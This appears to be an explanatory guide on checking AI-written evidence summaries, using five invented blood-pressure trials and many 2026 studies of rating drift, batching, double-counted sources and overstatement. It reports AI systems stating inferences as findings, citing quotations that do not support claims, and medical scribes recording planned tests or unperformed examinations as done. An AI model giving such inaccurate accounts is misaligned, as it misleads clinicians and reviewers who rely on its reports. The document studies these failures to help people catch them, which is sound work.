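Temkit also reports that the position of the earlier verdicts doesn't matter, but the evidence is weak. The test put five negative-leaning turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn conversation. The two models shifted by 36 to 39 points wherever the five turns were. In the main experiment, though, the same models shifted by 30 and 45 points on the same code items after 50 balanced turns alone. The five turns may have added nothing to the shift, in which case their position could not have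 mattered.

The earlier turns had their full effect only when they contained verdicts. When Temkit replaced those turns with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

### From conversations to sections

Applying these results to the grid is an extrapolation. In Temkit's experiment, every verdict was a separate turn. For the grid, the model writes all five sections in one answer and has all five papers in its context from the start. By the time it rates Study E, it has written only four ratings, fewer than in the shortest conversation tested. The grid's risk-of-bias scale also has three levels instead of the experiment's two.

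A smaller experiment by Temkit more closely resembles the grid, because three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. When the items ran from good to bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but this would have happened without any drift because the items were getting worse. When good and bad items alternated, the share showed no significant trend.

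The results are still a reason to check borderline ratings most closely. Study C lost one patient in five, which a careful reader rated "some concerns". A model might rate this more leniently right after Study B, which has a more obvious flaw, than right after Study A, which has none. A reviewer could test this by reordering the studies and checking whether C's rating changes.

The shift also depends on model size. On the mixed scale, it averaged 12 points for GPT-4.1 Nano but only about 4 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test. Newer models have since replaced both and may shift even less.

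### Screening studies in batches

Putting many items into one prompt is closer to what the reviewer does. A systematic review starts with someone reading hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies are relevant. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tests Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini on this task, using 6,642 candidate studies from five software engineering reviews. Each model judged every study alone and again in a batch of 20.

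Their main measure is the decision flip rate, the share of studies whose decision changes between two conditions. They also tested a much smaller change, adding one sentence that told the model what share of the candidates was relevant. The table gives the range of flip rates across the five reviews.

| What changed | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| From one study per prompt to twenty | 5.6–26.7% | 1.3–14.0% |
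| Added sentence, one study per prompt | 0.9–2.3% | 0.5–6.3% |
| Added sentence, twenty studies per prompt | 0% | 0.9–9.3% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, so they can't fully separate the effect of batching from random variation. A model may give different decisions when it receives the same prompt twice, and they did not measure how often that happens. They also used a single shuffle of the studies, so some flips may be due to the particular neighbours a study had.

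Random variation probably explains little of the result for Llama. Its batched decisions on all 6,642 studies were identical with and without the added sentence, which would be very unlikely if they varied much from run to run. The case is weaker for GPT-5-mini, because the added sentence alone changed up to 9.3% of its decisions, not far below the 14.0% maximum for batching.

### A better score with more decisions made worse

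A total score is a poor guide to consistency. In one of the five reviews, 71 of the 2,048 candidate studies were relevant. Llama's score on that review rose from 0.37 to 0.46 with batching, even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved.

The explanation is in the score, called F2, which penalises a missed relevant study four times as heavily as an irrelevant one let in. Let *T* be the number of relevant studies the model includes, *M* the number of relevant studies it misses, and *W* the number of irrelevant studies it wrongly includes:

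$$F_2 = \frac{5T}{5T + 4M + W}$$

Hida and colleagues' figures imply that Llama accepted 29 relevant studies it had previously rejected, rejected 13 relevant ones it had previously accepted, and accepted 72 more irrelevant ones. So *T* rose by 16, *M* fell by 16 and *W* rose by 72. This added 80 to the numerator and 80 − 64 + 72 = 88 to the denominator, which raises any fraction that starts at 0.37.

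The higher score is valid. Someone who wants to miss as few studies as possible might gladly read 72 extra abstracts for a net gain of 16 relevant ones. But the score doesn't show that the model missed 13 relevant studies in the batch that it had found when it judged them alone. Similarly, a new version of the reviewer's prompt could raise the share of correct cells while making some previously correct cells wrong. The reviewer would notice this only by comparing the two grids cell by cell.

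The direction of the changes also differed between reviews. In the four reviews where under 20% of the candidates were relevant, batching made Llama include more studies. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, Llama included a net total of about 76 fewer out of 300. GPT-5-mini also included fewer studies in that review, by 11 percentage points.

Hida and colleagues suggest that a model might tend towards including an intermediate share of each batch. This is a guess, since there was only one balanced review. If it is right, it would matter for any parallel ratings. For example, a model that rates five trials together might spread them across "low", "some concerns" and "high" even if all five have the same serious flaw.

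Neither model was among the leading ones when the researchers ran the test in spring 2026, and a batch of 20 abstracts differs from a set of five full papers. The flip rates are best read as a reason to test batching on one's own material. The researchers recommend first running a sample of items individually, to compare with the batch results.

### The order and wording of the questions

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) kept the items the same and changed the order of the questions, whereas the examples so far kept the questions the same and changed the surrounding items. Nine models rated 70 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. In the original prompt, the first eight questions ran from mild (how negative is the comment?) to extreme (does it call for killing a large group of people?). The second version reversed the order of these eight.

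To compare the two versions, the researchers used a Rasch model, a statistical method that separates the strictness of a rater from the difficulty of the questions:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that a rater chooses level *k* on the answer scale rather than the level below it. On the right, *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how high a bar the question sets, *τ<sub>k</sub>* is the extra step needed to reach level *k*, and *α* is the rater's own threshold. A rater with a high *α* needs stronger content before it calls a comment hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol took *θ* and *δ* from human ratings and kept them fixed, so that a different *α* in the second version would reflect a change in the model's threshold.

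Putting the extreme questions first raised the threshold for a more hateful rating in most models, but significantly in only four: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of a comment being rated at the next, more hateful level were 1.31 times as high with the original order for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 times as high for GPT-OSS 120B. For GPT-OSS 120B, putting the extreme questions first would lower a 50% chance of the higher rating to about 35%.

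The four affected models also had the lowest scores on an index of general ability. Question order may therefore matter little to a reviewer who uses a leading model. The second prompt also left out an example from the question about dehumanising language, so the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of question order.

Question order doesn't cause drift if all the sections use the same order. In the grid, the model answers the same four questions in the same order for every trial, so the order should affect its strictness about equally in each. Order can cause drift when it differs between sections, for example if the reviewer adds a sixth trial later with a rearranged prompt.

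Asking each question in a separate prompt is another possible source of inconsistency. Sachdeva and Boudol also tested this and found that the threshold hardly moved for most models and didn't move at all for Claude Opus 4.6. But MiniMax M2.5 became much more likely to rate items as hateful. A reviewer who runs most of the grid in one prompt and then redoes a few cells individually might be mixing two standards.

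Rewording the prompt can have larger effects. In a preliminary draft, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report that small choices such as prompt phrasing or the model used shifted text-labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points. If the reviewer improves the definition of "some concerns" after the first three trials, the model should redo those ratings, because they are no longer on the same scale as the later ones.

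### Standards that depend on the subject

A model's threshold can also depend on what the item is about. Sachdeva and Boudol had the same nine models rate 5,990 comments aimed at 14 social groups, and estimated a separate adjustment to each model's threshold for each group. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models had a lower threshold for rating comments about Muslims as hateful than their ratings of other comments would predict, and most had a higher threshold for comments about gay people.

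These differences are measured against a scale built from human ratings, so uneven human judgments could explain some of them. They still show that giving a model one instruction doesn't guarantee that it will apply the same threshold throughout. In the grid, a model might similarly find more faults in Study B because the drug's manufacturer paid for it. The instruction asks about funding and risk of bias separately, so the same flaw should get the same rating in Study B as in Study E, which a hospital foundation funded. One way to test for this is to hide the funders while the model rates the trials.

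### Counting the same evidence twice

The final comparison also needs a standard for how much weight each source deserves. Suppose Study E's discussion section quotes Study B's result, a fall of 8.4 mmHg, and a conference abstract among the sources reports it again. The figure then appears three times, but all three mentions come from the same 180 patients. A model that counts mentions would overstate the support for the large effect.

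In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on this kind of mistake with 500 short fictional cases. In each case, the model read conflicting or incomplete reports, for example about which cabinet holds a binder, and had to choose the better supported of two answers. They then changed one feature of the reports and measured how often the choice changed.

Three of these changes distinguish repetition from new evidence. The researchers first repeat a report, then have a second person pass on the same underlying record, and finally give the second person a separate record. Only the last adds evidence, so a model that weighs sources well should respond to it and ignore the other two. The table shows how much the choices of the three most relevant models changed, in percentage points, on the 300 most tightly controlled cases.

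| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal. Claude Opus 4.7 gave weight to repetition, and its combined response to the two empty changes was as large as its response to new evidence. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol in the opposite direction, as if repeating a report made it less credible. This is also a mistake, because repetition does not weaken a report.

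When the researchers asked directly which record each report came from, Claude Opus 4.7 answered correctly 97.4% of the time and the other two models always did, so the models had the information. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, showed the same gap between recognising information and using it with the reliability of sources. It almost always recognised which of two sources had the better track record, but swapping their track records never changed its choice. The swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time. A reviewer therefore can't test how a model weighs evidence by asking it whether two papers report the same trial.

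How a model weighs evidence also depends on how the evidence is arranged. In another part of the same benchmark, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by only 0.7 points when the reports came from separate records instead of a shared one, compared with 42.3 points in the table. In the grid, a model might therefore discount a repeated result in one section but count it twice in the final comparison.

The order of reports in the prompt can also affect a model's answer. GPT-5.4 was 13.8 points less likely to choose an answer if the report supporting it came first, even though the times of the events stayed the same. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference was 43.7 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol showed almost no effect.

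Zhang and colleagues also gave three Qwen models a rule to consider whether reports came from independent evidence and not to treat repeats as corroboration. These models already had the facts laid out by source. The rule increased their response to a separate record by 19 to 22 points, but a second speaker with the same record still moved their choices by 8 to 17 points, hardly less than before. The rule apparently increased the weight the models gave to independent evidence more than it reduced the weight they gave to copies.

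Removing duplicate results before the model compares anything is more dependable. The reviewer can ask for the trial registration number or patient group behind each result, merge the results that match, and then request the comparison.

### Figures that cannot all be true

When standards drift between sections, an answer's ratings become hard to compare. Sections can also contradict each other. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the logical quality of long reports that models write from web sources, describes a clear case of such a contradiction.

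The report divided Chinese households into nine income groups. It put the upper middle class at 1% of all households, or about 3.2 million, the ordinary middle class at 10%, and a moderately prosperous group at 45%. The fifth group had "about 80 million households", and groups six to nine together made up about 25%.

If 3.2 million households are 1% of the total, there are about 320 million households, and the 80 million in the fifth group are 25%. The shares then add up to 106%, before counting the richest group. The report also called the fifth group the lower half of 75% of households. That would be 37.5%, or 120 million households, and would raise the total to 118.5%.

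Each percentage looks plausible alone, but together they add up to more than 100%. Overlapping groups could explain the excess, but the report didn't include whether the groups overlapped. Zhao and colleagues recommend stating this, using the same total for every percentage, and adding up the shares. They chose this example from reports that often lost in comparisons with others, so it shows how such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

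People also find consistency hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare pairs of reports on eight aspects of logical quality, using specific questions as a guide. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.42 for internal consistency and between 0.68 and 0.78 for the other seven aspects. One likely reason is that conflicting statements can be pages apart, so different readers notice different conflicts.

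A model judge that reads the whole report at once has similar limits. Researchers trained their own judge and tested it on reports containing faults they had planted. Among its weaknesses was catching faults spread over several sentences, such as a condition that gradually changes or a claim that gradually becomes broader. The judge tended not to mark a report down when no single sentence was clearly wrong. The researchers suggest this was because its training gave general reasons for preferring one report to another but didn't identify the sentences that conflicted.

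### Comparing claims in pairs

A more systematic check splits the answer into separate claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It enrolled 412" becomes "Study A enrolled 412 patients". A person or a model judge then compares the claims two at a time and decides whether the two can both be true.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims. For *n* claims it is

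$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Twenty claims, one for each cell of the grid, make 190 pairs, and a long report with 200 claims makes 19,900. Checking that many pairs is expensive, and even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of compatible pairs, it would raise about 199 false alarms. Few people would read them all carefully.

Most of those pairs contain unrelated claims. Study A's sample size, for example, can't contradict Study D's funding source. Grouping the claims by subject and comparing only within groups eliminates most of the comparisons. If the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs, for a total of 900. At the same error rate, that means about nine false alarms.

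The saving depends on the groups being reasonably even in size. If one group held 105 of the claims and the other 19 held five each, the total would be 5,650 pairs. A catch-all group such as "general findings" could therefore undo much of the saving.

Grouping claims can also separate two that contradict each other. For example, the claim that Study D is "the only trial with more than 400 patients" is false because Study A had 412. If claims are grouped by study, this one goes under D and A's sample size goes under A, so the check never compares them. Claims with words such as "only", "largest", "all" or "none" are about several studies and need to go in the group for each. Grouping by question as well as by study would also catch this contradiction, because both claims are about sample size.

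Comparing statements two at a time misses some contradictions. In the household report, a 45% share for one group is compatible with 25% for another, and nearly every other pair of shares is compatible too. The conflict appears only when someone adds up all the shares. Similarly, the five trials in the grid enrolled 2,233 patients in total, but if the comparison gave a total of 2,500, no single trial's sample size would contradict it. Checking totals, percentages and rankings requires a calculation over the whole group, which ordinary software can do more reliably than a model judge.

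Some apparent contradictions are harmless. If Study A screened 590 patients and enrolled 412, "590 patients took part in screening" and "the trial had 412 patients" are both true. Each claim should therefore keep its unit, its date and the group of people it describes. Without these details, the judge may report a conflict that doesn't exist or invent an explanation for a real one.

When the check finds a real contradiction, the reviewer still has to open the paper to find out which statement is wrong. If the model wrote 590 as the sample size in both places, the check would find nothing, even if 590 were wrong.

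The check can miss drift for a similar reason. "Study B has a high risk of bias" and "Study E has some concerns" are compatible because they describe different trials. If both ratings rest on the same reason, the standard has drifted, but the reviewer can see this only when the reasons are given. The reviewer should ask for the reason in the same cell as the rating, then read down the risk-of-bias column for trials that have the same reason but different ratings.

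## How inference comes to be written as a finding

A complete and consistent grid can still contain claims that the model inferred from a paper but didn't mark as inferences.

Current systems still often write inferences as findings. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that write reports from many sources. Even the two best materially overstated the evidence in more than a quarter of their main conclusions.

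### Four routes from source to overstatement

The table gives one example of each route from the five invented trials.

| Route | In the papers | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | Study C's authors write that the drug "may lower" blood pressure | "Study C found that the drug lowers blood pressure." |
| Widened result | Study A enrolled only people over 60 | "Study A shows that the drug works in adults." |
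| Joined sources | Study A found a fall of 6.1 mmHg; Study D's introduction mentions that lower blood pressure prevents strokes | "The drug prevents strokes." |
| Expected event recorded as observed | Study E's methods section schedules a check-up after a year, but the paper has no results from it | "Doctors examined the patients again after a year." |

Any of the four answers might be true. The drug may well prevent strokes, but none of the five trials counted them, so a reviewer who cites Study A for that claim is citing evidence the study doesn't contain.

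People also write inferences as findings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' own notes with transcripts of the consultations. One clinician had said "i think you've got a little contusion" but recorded it as a definite diagnosis. Models may have picked up some of this habit from the human writing they learn from.

### Wider claims in summaries of research

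The main study of widened results is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. They then compared the conclusions in each summary with those in the original, looking for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a general statement with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
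- a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

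That figure is an odds ratio. If *p*<sub>model</sub> and *p*<sub>expert</sub> are the shares of summaries with a broad conclusion, it is

$$\frac{p_{\text{model}}/(1-p_{\text{model}})}{p_{\text{expert}}/(1-p_{\text{expert}})}$$

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the result as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference in probability. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the experts' share.

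The study also counts some changes that would mislead few readers. For example, one abstract said weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and the summary said it "is associated" with less cancer. Other changes matter more. One trial compared two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide with a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit.

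Asking most models for accuracy made their summaries worse. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts contained such a conclusion.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

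Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording of the accuracy request, so a more specific instruction might do better, such as "Report results in the past tense and name the patients studied" for the grid. They recommend past-tense summaries but didn't test an instruction to write them. They did find that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

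All ten models date from before April 2025, so these counts describe only older models, but a later survey suggests that the preference for general statements persists in newer ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including general statements without quantities, more highly than either laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly disliked them. If a model rates sweeping statements as more credible than people do, it may also write more of them.

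### What a model misses by reading only the abstract

A model may also overstate a result because it read only the abstract, where authors tend to be more confident. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

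Thelwall concludes that models relying on abstracts may express too much certainty. The study doesn't test this directly, because no model wrote a summary from an abstract alone. The ratings also came from a single model that was given the whole article, and Thelwall did not compare them with human ratings. They are still a reason for reviewers to supply full papers and ask for each trial's limitations, which authors often put in the discussion.

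A system can cite a source without reading it. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the web pages it cited. Yet it was one of the two systems least prone to overstatement, so reading few pages doesn't necessarily lead to a poor result.

### Conclusions that join several sources

Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. One report concluded that a certain way of generating images looked more promising than diffusion, its main rival. One of the cited papers reported a win in human evaluations but a lower score than a diffusion model on an automatic test, and other cited papers found diffusion or mixed methods competitive.

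To find such cases, the researchers extract a report's main conclusions and run two model agents over all the documents it cites. One looks for evidence that supports the conclusions, and the other for anything that limits or contradicts them. A model judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table covers the five commercial systems on the largest of four sets of questions, with 430 to 445 conclusions per system.

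| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The percentages depend on how strict the judge is, and an agent assigned to find objections will usually find some. The differences between systems are more informative because all went through the same procedure. Severe overstatement was rare in every system here except Gemini's.

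*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors enter in three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several model agents pass material along. A searcher collects and condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters. The paper compares sentences from each agent with the material that agent received, so that inherited errors aren't attributed to it.

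They counted four kinds of mistake. A sentence could contain something the input didn't support (a hallucination), rely on input that had no citation, have no citation itself, or lack some of the citations it needed. For snippets copied word for word, they checked only whether the snippet left out necessary context. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or snippets with a mistake.

| Agent's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
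|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher: written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Mistakes are much more common once an agent combines documents. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, whereas AI-Q's summarises all the results of a search together. In MS-Agent, about 48% of the reporter's sentences contained a hallucination, compared with at most 0.9% of the searcher's. This is the clearest comparison because the reporter runs on a stronger model than the searcher, so a weak model can't explain the difference.

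Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports to their origin. They started with the orchestrator and stopped at the first agent that had made a mistake. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, they attributed the error only to the orchestrator. By this method, the orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults. AI-Q's researcher still made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, even though most of the errors in the final reports were attributed to the orchestrator.

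Two changes to AI-Q each seemed to raise the share of claims supported by their citations, from 64.5% to about 70%. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of the gain may be chance. Applying the first change to the five trials would mean having the model write the comparison from passages in the papers instead of from its own summaries.

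### Events that never happened

The clearest evidence of expected events recorded as real ones comes from AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors and written scenarios, so none of the notes describe real patients. One model listed possible errors in the notes. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 618 possible errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

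Two of the three products documented physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The product had apparently recorded the patient's own account as the clinician's observation.

There were 42 such findings, but many were duplicates because several searches could flag the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. They don't know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone, so they can't say how often this happens.

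All three products also recorded planned tests as done. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done in the clinic that day. In another, the clinician proposed a thumb splint (a thumb spica) and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied".

Fox and colleagues didn't test why this happens. An examination usually follows a description of symptoms, so the model may be continuing that pattern. The layout of the note may also contribute, since a compulsory field can lead a model to invent a value.

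Papers about trials also create many chances to report an inference as a finding. Their methods sections describe planned follow-up visits, safety checks and extra analyses, some of which may never have taken place. If an answer mentions one of these, the reviewer should look for it in the results section.

### Why a real quotation may not support the claim

A quotation can match its source word for word without supporting the claim it is cited for. Part of the problem is how software finds sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems search by similarity of topic. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else.

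A model can also produce an answer from general knowledge and then attach a quotation on the same subject, whereas a person who looks something up finds the passage first and takes the answer from it. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving four models the public records of 16 invented companies and 128 questions about each. The models had to support their answers with exact quotations, and a judge decided whether the quotations established the answers. The table covers only correct answers with word-for-word quotations.

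| Model | Original records | After adding articles that stated many of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 30% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 27% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 48% |

In one case, a model answered that a company was not preparing to raise money, and cited a sentence about last year's accounts. Most companies aren't raising money at any given time, so the guess was likely to be right, but the quotation didn't support it. The improvement in the second column suggests that irrelevant quotations are most common when the source doesn't contain the answer. The cell most at risk in the grid is Study C's funding source, because the paper doesn't name one.

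A relevant quotation can still mislead. "Blood pressure fell by 8.4 mmHg" might describe the change in patients who took the drug, when the reviewer asked how much more it fell in them than in other patients. The quotation might also come from an introduction that describes someone else's trial, or the next sentence might limit the result to one age group.

A report can also contain the correct facts without valid citations for them. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) asked three models for reports on data from a phone, and scored the facts and the citations separately. All three included all 27 facts the researchers were looking for. Gemini gave valid citations in 168 of the 189 places that needed one, and Qwen in 145 of 189. Llama gave no valid citations in 135 places.

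### Checking an answer claim by claim

The most direct check compares each claim with its source. Suppose the answer contains this passage:

> Patients and doctors in Study B knew who received the drug, so the trial probably overstates its effect. The benefit was still present after a year.

1. **Confirm that the source exists.** This is trivial for five papers that the reviewer supplied, but not for sources a model found online. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that 3–13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. Their free tool, urlhealth, tries each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. Models that used it to correct their own citations cut the share of dead addresses to under 1%.

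2. **Split the text into single claims.** The passage contains three, because the first sentence combines a fact with a conclusion. Each claim should keep its hedges, so "probably" has to stay. Words such as "so" and "because" need attention as well, since they assert that one thing follows from another.

3. **Find the passage behind each claim.** The reviewer should search the paper as well as read the quotation that the model supplied, and should read the sentences around it.

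4. **Label the claim.** It is *stated* if the passage establishes it without further reasoning. It is *inferred* if it follows reasonably from the passage with the help of something else, and *unsupported* if it doesn't.

| Claim | What Study B's paper contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and doctors knew who received the drug | "This was an open-label trial." | Stated |
| The trial probably overstates the drug's effect | The same sentence, but no comment on how this affected the result | Inferred |
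| The benefit was still present after a year | "Participants will return for a final visit at 12 months." | Unsupported |

The first claim uses none of the paper's words, but "open-label" means that everyone knew who received the drug. The second depends on outside knowledge that trials of this kind tend to exaggerate benefits. It is useful to the reviewer and should stay, with its basis made clear: "The paper doesn't discuss this, but open-label trials tend to overstate benefits." The third includes a real quotation about the right trial and date, but it describes a plan. The model should delete the claim or replace it with "The researchers planned a visit at 12 months; the paper gives no results from it."

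Recording contradictions separately from other unsupported claims helps, because contradictions need to be corrected, not just removed. The reviewer should also note whether the citation points to the right passage, whatever label the claim receives. A claim about all five trials needs more than one supporting passage. "The drug works well in older patients" may have good support in Study A and none in the other four, so the reviewer also has to look for contrary evidence.

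The six model-written reports in Das and colleagues' study contained 612 claims. Of these, 424 were supported, 163 unsupported, four contradicted and four overstated or incomplete. The researchers excluded the other 17. Three of the reports covered a second phone, for which the rules allowed no findings, but the models still made 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported.

A model judge can do some of this checking. Hirsch and colleagues' version first collects every passage that might support a sentence and tests whether the passages together establish it. It then repeats the test with only the passages the sentence cites. On 50 sentences, its verdict matched the human one 76% of the time. It chose from more labels than the three used here, but a similar error rate would mean about five wrong verdicts on a twenty-cell grid. The two human annotators didn't fully agree either. Cohen's kappa,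 which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71 between them and 0.62 between the method and the final human verdicts.

### Where to draw the line

Most checks label a claim either supported or unsupported, and a reasonable inference fits neither label well. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that strict checks penalize good medical notes. For example, if a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, a doctor would expect the note to suggest an ulcer, even if nobody mentioned one during the visit.

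One study arranges claims on a scale: directly stated, reworded, reasonably inferred, speculative and contradicted. A model judge that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of the claims in notes on 100 consultations. A second judge, which also accepted reasonable inferences, flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

The researchers work for Augnito, a vendor in this field that benefits from a lower error rate. The second judge could also look up medical terms and search the facts from every section of the note, whereas the first might flag a penicillin allergy in the treatment plan as unsupported because the supporting fact was in another section. The drop of 26 points therefore isn't all due to accepting inferences. Similar totals can also hide disagreement about which claims are wrong.

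Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of the standard more carefully by giving one model the same 1,295 possible errors under two instructions. The model kept 9.3% when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. In the full census, which used the strict standard, the category kept least often was plans or possibilities written as done or definite, at 4.5%. Reviewers may therefore disagree most about this kind of error, such as a scheduled visit recorded as completed.

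The right standard depends on what the reader needs. A doctor may want the probable diagnosis in the note, but a reviewer who will cite Study B needs to know what the study reported. With three labels, the answer can include the inference without presenting it as the study's finding. The reviewer still has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether "one in five" counts as stated or inferred when Study C reports that 19 of its 96 patients dropped out. Either choice works if it is the same for all five trials.

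### Whether a model can label its own inferences

The simplest approach is to have the model mark each claim as stated or inferred while it writes, but there is some reason to doubt that this works. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), 22 open-weight models graded the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale and did no better than chance. A simple statistical method applied to the models' internal activity did better, with a median score of 71.8 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, though it relied largely on the wording of the claims.

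This is a harder task than labelling claims in the grid, because the models saw only the claim and not the study behind it. About 96% of the graded claims also came from one database, where the grade depended on how a trial ranked against the others there, which no reader could work out from a single sentence. The result is a good reason to show a model the evidence before asking how strong it is, but it is little guide to how reliable a model's labels are when it has the paper.

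Al Ameen's results are closer to the reviewer's situation, because the models had the records and still attached quotations to guesses. Al Ameen also built a system that labels answers by procedure. It gives an answer the highest grade only if a fixed rule can reproduce it from the recorded evidence alone, and it labels anything based on what is usually true as a guess. It labeled 465 of its 512 correct answers as guesses.

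Only 54 answers earned the highest grade. Of the 45 that Al Ameen could score clearly, 42 were right. An answer with this grade is guaranteed to follow from the evidence by the rule, but the rule can be wrong. In one case, the system took "around 400 of the team" as a company's total headcount, which was actually 450.

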